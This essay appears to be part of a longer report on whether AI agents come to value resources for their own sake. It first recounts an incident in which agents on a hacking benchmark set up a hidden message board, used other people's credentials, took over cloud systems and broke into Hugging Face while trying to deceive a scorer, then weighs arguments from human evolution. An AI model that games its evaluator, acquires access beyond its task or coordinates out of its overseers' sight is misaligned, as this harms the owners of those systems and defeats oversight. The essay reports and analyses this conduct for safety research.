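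OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. This was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs, and agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but some of them found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

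On the way, the agents acquired several resources that could serve many purposes. They used other people's login credentials and took over a rented cloud computing environment, which gave them freer access to the internet. They also gained administrator access to the package store.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, written before METR's findings came out, calls the intrusion a clear instance of unauthorised resource acquisition and also an example of goal misgeneralisation. The agents did acquire resources without permission. But goal misgeneralisation requires that the rewards in training were correct, and OpenAI has not published enough about the training to establish that.

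METR concludes that the main motive for the attack seemed to be learning how an automated scorer worked, rather than stealing answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for a way to deceive it. They hoped that records of other test runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show how the scorer worked.

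The agents wrongly believed that the scorer checked their transcripts, and they took over other people's computers to get around that check. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

### Weighing the explanations for the intrusion

A plan to get a passing score, rather than to do the assigned task, explains most of this behaviour. The instructions allowed the agents to exploit only the specified weakness, and the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

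Some agents also weighed the benefits of a step against its drawbacks. One had prepared a script to interfere with the scoring, but removed it after estimating that it would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%. Another agent, which coordinated much of the work, hoped that Hugging Face's network was connected to the programs the agents were supposed to attack. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the network. That would fit an agent that sought access only as a means to an end, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

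There are few signs that the agents valued access for its own sake. In METR's paraphrase, one agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud computing service noted that the message board did not forbid using them, so it was free to see what they gave access to. It did not mention a use for them in that passage, but it may have been searching for something useful to the group's plan. None of the agents faced anything like the surplus test, in which more of a resource can no longer help with any other goal.

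Faulty rewards in earlier training may have contributed to the attack. It took place during an evaluation, and the scorer gave no extra credit for it, so any reward that encouraged this behaviour must have come from that training. OpenAI has disclosed that its agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If agents that shared access or ways of cheating scored better during training, the sharing would have been reinforced. METR did not investigate whether this happened.

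Random exploration helps explain how the message board began. The agent that started it had been creating test entries in the package store to see what it could do there, and only later realised that other agents could read them. Exploration does not explain the attack itself, which more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board soon joined, many in specialised roles.

The four explanations also don't account for why some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could benefit only the others. METR found a general inclination to help peers, and one researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. That training might explain why so many joined a plan they had not made, though the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and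 refused to take part.

The transcripts were so long that METR's investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse most of them. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of this model. METR warns that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying and may have described their reasoning too charitably.

### Other unplanned incidents

Before the attack, agents at OpenAI found a way on 26 June to gain administrator access to the same package store. METR read the transcript of the agent believed to have done so first. That agent discovered that others working on different tasks were already leaving messages there. By 4 July, the agents' traffic was heavy enough to cause an outage. OpenAI wiped the store and restarted its experiments on 7 July, and within about a day new agents were using it for messages again. The behaviour was therefore not a one-off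 accident, but the repetition does not show whether the agents wanted access for its own sake or kept being given the same kind of impossible task.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. METR collected them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Eighteen cases come from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents (mostly Anthropic's) and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR grades each case by how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it deceived people, so the totals do not show how many agents took resources.

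The list also cannot show how common such behaviour is. From more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating, METR selected the 18 that seemed most interesting as its own cases. For the public cases, it relied on what companies had noticed and chosen to disclose.

Some reports are too brief to interpret. Axios mentions an agent that decided to look for a job without being prompted, which might count as seeking money, but the one-sentence account omits the agent's instructions and reasoning.

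### Why the causes remain unclear

One well-documented incident can show that a behaviour is possible, but explaining it usually requires a comparison, such as running the same agent again when the resource is useless, or testing versions of the model saved before and after a stage of training. The investigators could not make such comparisons for the main model in the Hugging Face attack, a research system that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and METR never got to query it.

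ROME is openly available, so outsiders could test it. But the developers used lessons from the incident to create examples of safe behaviour for later training, so the released model may behave differently from the one that set off the alarms. If tests found no unsafe behaviour, that would not explain why the earlier version mined cryptocurrency.

Researchers would also need the training history. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour, work that could take weeks or months. The agreed scope of the Hugging Face investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details of the research model's training from the published report. Researchers can therefore use the transcripts to explain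 why the agents sought Hugging Face's data, but not what in their training led them to break in to get it.

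## Evidence from human evolution

Ngo and colleagues support the resource argument with a comparison to human evolution. They write that AI systems could learn a goal of acquiring resources much as humans evolved goals, such as gaining social approval, that were correlated with reproductive fitness in their ancestors' environment.

Each of the games described earlier had a single kind of task, whereas human ancestors had to find food, avoid danger, attract partners and raise children. If people came to want something for its own sake because it helped with all of these, then facing a wide range of tasks does not always stop a learner from valuing a means as an end in itself.

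### The parts of the comparison

The full comparison consists of three claims. First, natural selection favoured traits that raised reproductive fitness. Second, humans therefore came to want things that tracked fitness in ancestral conditions. Third, people still want these things where the link to fitness has weakened. Ngo and colleagues state only the first two, but the third is what makes the human case parallel to goal misgeneralisation, because a proxy goal causes trouble only where it differs from the intended one.

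| In evolution | In training | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Updates to a network's parameters | Selection changes how common genes are and never adjusts a living brain |
| Reproductive fitness | The training reward | Nobody chose fitness as a target, and what raises it varies with the environment |
| Ancestral conditions | The training distribution | People also learn throughout their own lives |
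| The genome | The trained parameters | A genome builds a brain, which then does its own learning |
| Wanting approval or rich food | A proxy goal | Many people also want children |
| Modern conditions | Use after training | Selection continues |

The peppered moths of England show that the analogy in the second row is loose. Most of the moths were pale until industrial soot blackened their surroundings and made dark moths harder for birds to see. Dark moths then became common, and pale ones recovered when the air cleared. Selection favoured opposite colours at different times, whereas a reward for opening chests favours opening chests in every maze.

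Most of the dispute concerns the fourth row, because it affects whether human wants resemble the goals of a trained network at all.

### Social approval

Ngo and colleagues cite 2013 work by the psychologists Leary and Cottrell for the claim about approval. Leary (2015) gives an evolutionary account of the same motive in *Emotional responses to interpersonal rejection*. Acceptance by other people improved fitness, so humans developed mechanisms that alert them when they might lose that acceptance, along with emotions for dealing with the threat. Leary discusses seven of these emotions: hurt feelings, jealousy, loneliness, shame, guilt, social anxiety and embarrassment.

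Psychologists were slow to give this motive a central place. In *The Relentless Pursuit of Acceptance and Belonging*, Leary and Gabriel (2022) note that earlier theorists had described it under various names, but that social psychologists spent several decades focusing on motives within the individual, such as the desire for self-esteem or consistent beliefs. Interest widened after Baumeister and Leary published an article about it in 1995.

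It is easier to show that people want approval than to show how that desire arose. Researchers cannot count the surviving children of well-liked and disliked people in prehistoric bands. Children also learn early that approval brings food, help and protection, so some of the desire could come from experience. Ngo and colleagues allow for both evolution and learning when they write that humans "evolved (and grow up) seeking the approval of our local peers".

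They also point out that people now seek approval from huge numbers of strangers through social media, and that some hope for the admiration of later generations. Ancestral bands offered neither opportunity. This bears on the earlier suggestion that an agent with a patchwork of motives would be unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently. Humans have such a patchwork too, yet they invented new ways to win approval.

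A goal can extend in this way whether or not anyone intends it to. Ngo and colleagues give the example of InstructGPT, which was trained to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. The breadth of human approval-seeking therefore suggests that a learned goal of acquiring resources could extend to new kinds of resource, and equally that a learned goal of following instructions could extend to new tasks.

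### Rich food, status and wealth

A taste for sweet and fatty food is a familiar example of an evolved desire that is no longer useful. On the usual account, it helped when calories were scarce and causes overeating now that they are easy to buy. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) summarises animal experiments that fit the first part of this account. Animals have taste preferences from early infancy and will eagerly eat food that meets no obvious bodily need.

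Rich food may harm people's health without lowering their reproductive fitness, because much of the resulting illness comes after they have had their children. Food's appeal, unlike money's, also has a built-in limit because it depends on how full the animal is. People may eat too much, but they do stop. Selection seems to have produced a desire for enough food, with a generous margin, rather than for ever more of it.

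That limit resembles the result in the small games, where agents stopped gathering keys or shields if training had often given them a surplus. Every large meal creates a temporary surplus, and eating past it does harm. Stored wealth may have been different, because people who frequently moved camp could keep little of it and would seldom have had too much. If this conjecture is right, the evolved limits on a desire may depend on how often having too much did harm.

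Among the things people want, status and wealth most resemble the resources an AI might seek, because they are useful for almost any purpose. They plausibly once helped people raise more children, by securing food in a bad season, allies in a quarrel or a partner. Today, birth rates are generally lower in rich countries than in poor ones, yet people in rich countries still want money. This comparison does not show that wealth no longer helps individuals have more children. A rich person may still have more children than a poorer neighbour, and rich and poor countries also differ in education, city life and contraception.

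The desire for money is also problematic as evidence because money has existed for only a few thousand years, probably too short a time for natural selection to have produced a specific desire for it. People may want money because they learned what it buys, or because it satisfies older desires for security and status. Most people want it mainly as a means to other ends, as instrumental convergence would predict for any agent with goals of its own.

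Approval is therefore the closest parallel to the resource argument, even though wealth sounds more like a resource. The goodwill of others helps with many different tasks, as money and computing power do, but unlike money it was available throughout human evolution. People also often seem to want it for its own sake. They can be hurt by rejection even from a stranger who has nothing to offer and whom they will never meet again.

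### Wants that do not depend on learning

Information, like resources, helps with many tasks, and experiments on curiosity are better evidence that evolved agents can value something useful for its own sake. The psychologist Clark Hull held that animals act to relieve basic needs, such as hunger, or to obtain things they have learned to associate with that relief. On this theory, an animal explores because exploring has led to food.

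Singh and colleagues list findings that the theory could not explain. Monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles with no reward for solving them. Under certain conditions, hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach somewhere new. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to reward.

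The most relevant finding is that animals lose interest in something they have learned to associate with food if food stops following it, but remain interested in exploring even when no food follows. This continued exploration resembles the surplus test for resources, because the animal keeps pursuing the means when it no longer brings the end. In these animals, a means kept its appeal without the benefit if selection had made it attractive, but not if it had become attractive through experience.

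### Why selection might favour wanting the means

An agent that wanted only the final result would never waste effort on a useless means, so it may seem odd that selection produced anything else. Computer simulations by Singh and his colleagues offer an explanation. They separate fitness, which measures how well an agent's whole life went, from the reward that the agent learns from during its life. A search program then looks for the reward function whose learners achieve the highest average fitness:

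$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\,[F(h)].$$

Here $E$ is an environment drawn at random, $h$ is the life history of an agent that learns there with reward function $r$, and $F(h)$ is the agent's fitness. The search, which models natural selection, scores agents only by fitness, but it can select a reward function that rewards other things.

The simulation closest to resource acquisition comes from Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. An agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The corners changed from one life to the next, so each agent had to learn where to go. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps, and this one did best:

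| State of the agent | Reward per step |
|---|---:|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

Agents were hungry most of the time, so the first two rows matter most. They amount to a penalty of 0.04 for each step of thirst. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only one also penalized thirst. The search therefore selected agents that were motivated to avoid thirst, even though it evaluated them only on food.

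Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only penalties close to that value improved it. Some reward functions made agents keep their thirst quenched far more of the time, but these agents ate less because water had become too attractive. Selection therefore favoured placing only a small value on the means.

A value this small might also do little harm in new conditions. Suppose thirst stopped interfering with eating. Once an agent with the best reward function learned this, it would do better to stay beside the food, where being fed earns at least 0.5 a step, than to leave to drink and gain 0.04 a step. The agent in the earlier example, which abandoned its task for 50 units, differed because the total value it placed on resources kept growing with the amount.

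Singh and colleagues' 2010 paper describes agents that pursued a means of getting food while it brought them none. The food was in two boxes, and an agent could eat only at the moment a box opened. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized hunger less when a box was opening, so agents ran back and forth between the empty boxes. When food appeared, they had already learned where to go and what to do. They would have had the same reason to continue if it had never appeared.

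In another simulation, for which the paper reports exact figures, a worm lay at the end of one of three corridors. The agent had to reach the end of that corridor to see the worm. After the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor.

| Reward given for | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---:|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Mostly for actions not tried recently, and a little for eating | 408.7 |

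The agent rewarded only for eating did worse than one that moved at random. It planned with a world model that kept predicting worms where it had found them before, and it usually got stuck. Valuing novelty got it moving again.

In both papers, valuing the means makes up for a weakness in the agent. In the box game, life was too short for an agent to learn everything from food alone. In the corridors, the agent could not see the worm or remember where it had already looked, so more time would not have helped. Singh and colleagues quote a similar conclusion from Samuelson and Swinkels. An agent that fully understood how the world works would do best by caring only about its number of descendants, but an agent without that understanding does better if it values intermediate steps such as eating.

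This gives a reason, missing from the resource argument, why training might favour a policy that values resources in themselves over one that gathers them only when they help. A coding agent that is bad at estimating how long jobs take might score better if it always wanted spare computing time. But the reason weakens as the agent's estimates improve, and an agent that estimated accurately would score at least as well by gathering only what each job required. A value that training had already instilled might remain, provided it reduced reward only slightly.

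The simulations also show only which agents would do well, not whether gradient-based training would produce them. The researchers wrote down thousands of reward functions and tried each one, whereas neural network training makes small changes to parameters and has no such list to choose from.

### Whether the lesson transfers to training

Ngo and colleagues compare resources with evolved goals in only one sentence, in brackets. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on evolution far more, using it as a cautionary tale in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the tale is meant to counter the intuition that continually selecting AI systems for friendly responses will produce friendly systems.

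In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, one speaker predicts that the goals of the first superintelligence will bear no resemblance to what its makers trained it for. The other, Simplicia, replies that experience contradicts this, since people train networks for very specific tasks all the time. The resource argument rests on a weaker claim than the first speaker's, which is that a system that learns its tasks through training may also come to value something that helped with most of them.

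**Genomes and brains.** Pope (2023) makes the most detailed objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when the abilities of AI systems suddenly outrun the methods for controlling their goals, but part of the essay deals with goals directly. Pope argues that selection slightly adjusts the genome once per generation, and in between, each brain learns for itself. At a conservative two updates a second for 20 years, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each one that selection makes, and what it has learned is lost at death. Fitness is not among the signals that a brain learns from, so Pope finds it unsurprising that people don't pursue it.

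Developers rarely train AI systems this way. Pope cites meta-learning, a method that does have an inner and an outer level. One version used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner level as on the outer one, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner learning.

Pope also argues that ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs, because each person learns afresh in the world they are born into, rather than one system "trained" in ancestral conditions and "deployed" in modern ones. On this view, a modern person who craves approval learned to want it because their brain rewarded approval throughout their life, not because they carried an old goal into a new setting. That looks more like training on a faulty reward than like goal misgeneralisation, whereas the resource argument is supposed to work even when rewards are correct.

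This is a strong objection to using people's learned values as evidence for the argument, but it is weaker against using their inborn rewards. Selection acted only on fitness, yet it produced brains that reward approval and exploration, as happened with water in the simulations. But selection built a reward system for a learner, and nobody knows whether training a network directly on many tasks would create anything similar. An AI agent that works for days on one task, learning from its own notes and mistakes, may be somewhat closer to the two-level case of evolution and lifetime learning than the systems Pope had in mind.

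*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (peralice, 2026) adds that evolution may have had no better option. To do better, a genome would have to make an adult care about an idea as abstract as genetic fitness, whatever environment the adult grew up in, and according to the post this is impossible. Evolution's failure to do it is therefore weak evidence about training, which adjusts the network itself. The fair comparison would be to a developer who tried to give an AI system the right goals by choosing only its architecture and training settings.

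The objection is especially strong for language models, because training can build on concepts they already have, whereas our ancestors had no concept of fitness for natural selection to build on. But language models probably have a concept of resources as well as one of the intended task, and the objection doesn't establish which of the two training would strengthen.

Pope thinks that people's learning during their own lives is a much more informative comparison than evolution. A reader commenting on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* agrees, arguing that brains and neural networks both learn through many small local updates, but ranks experiments on language models above either comparison.

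For resources, the evidence from this comparison is mixed. People and animals come to value things that have led to reward, and a miser's love of money may begin this way. But in the animal experiments, these learned values faded once the reward stopped. A network that kept learning might likewise stop valuing resources once they no longer helped it get reward. Ngo and colleagues assume that training has ended, however, in which case the network could not unlearn the value through further updates.

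**Inspection and correction.** Natural selection has no foresight, whereas developers can test a system, notice that it hoards resources and retrain it. Pope argues that no sensible developer would copy certain features of evolution, including the lack of any supervision during an organism's lifetime. Ngo and colleagues accept that testing and further training could penalise some bad goals, but they expect a system that understands its situation to misbehave in ways it predicts nobody will detect. Inspecting the network's internals is not yet a reliable alternative. According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book's view, engineers know even less about how a model's parameters produce its behaviour than biologists know about how DNA does.

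Hoarding should be easier to detect than most bad goals, because money and computing time leave records. But a system that gathers extra resources and puts most of them to good use would be hard to detect, because its records would look like those of a system working diligently on its task.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* denies that evolution failed, arguing that human intelligence enormously increased our species' success by evolution's own measure. It adds that if intelligent species commonly lost interest in reproducing, we should find traces of some that died out, such as the ruins of ancient elephant cities. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* similarly argues that most people want a future with many people like themselves. It suggests that drives other than reproduction led humans to build industrial civilisation, which supported a population explosion.

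Contraception is also a less clear-cut example than it seems. People limited the size of their families long before modern methods existed, and sexual desire was never their only reason for having children. Many people want children and enjoy looking after them, so some of the motives that selection favoured still lead people to have and raise children, much as they did before.

These points count against the claim that training produces goals with no relation to its target. They are weaker evidence against the resource argument, which predicts that an agent will value something useful and may therefore do very well for a long time. If human drives for status, comfort and knowledge did help the population grow, they are examples of means to fitness that people valued for their own sake. In another comment on *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a reader observes that humans produce far more babies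 than chance would predict but far fewer than they could, and that whether this counts as success is a matter of interpretation.

### How much one case can show

Pope concludes that nobody should cite evolution as evidence about AI, because the causes of the human outcome are understood and absent from AI development. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would also rule out most other arguments from comparable cases. The objection has some merit, since a comparison can be useful when only some of the causes are shared. The genomic bottleneck does not occur in AI training, but two other causes could: a means that helps with many tasks, and an agent that cannot work out everything it will need.

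*The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts only the weakest version of the argument, that a process selecting agents by some standard may produce agents with goals other than meeting that standard. Human evolution establishes this, and the human desire for approval suggests that such a goal can be to get something that is useful for many purposes.

It cannot establish how often this happens. Suppose that someone treated human evolution as a random draw from all the processes that select agents by results, and began by considering every possible rate of such outcomes equally likely. After one positive case, the probability that the true rate is below $q$ is

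$$P(\text{rate}<q)=q^{2}.$$

The middle 95% of this distribution runs from about 16% to 99%, which rules out very little. Even this range overstates the evidence, because writers didn't pick human evolution at random but chose it knowing how it turned out. Monkeys that solve puzzles without a reward and rats that cross electrified grids add more species to the evidence, but all of them were shaped by the same process, natural selection.
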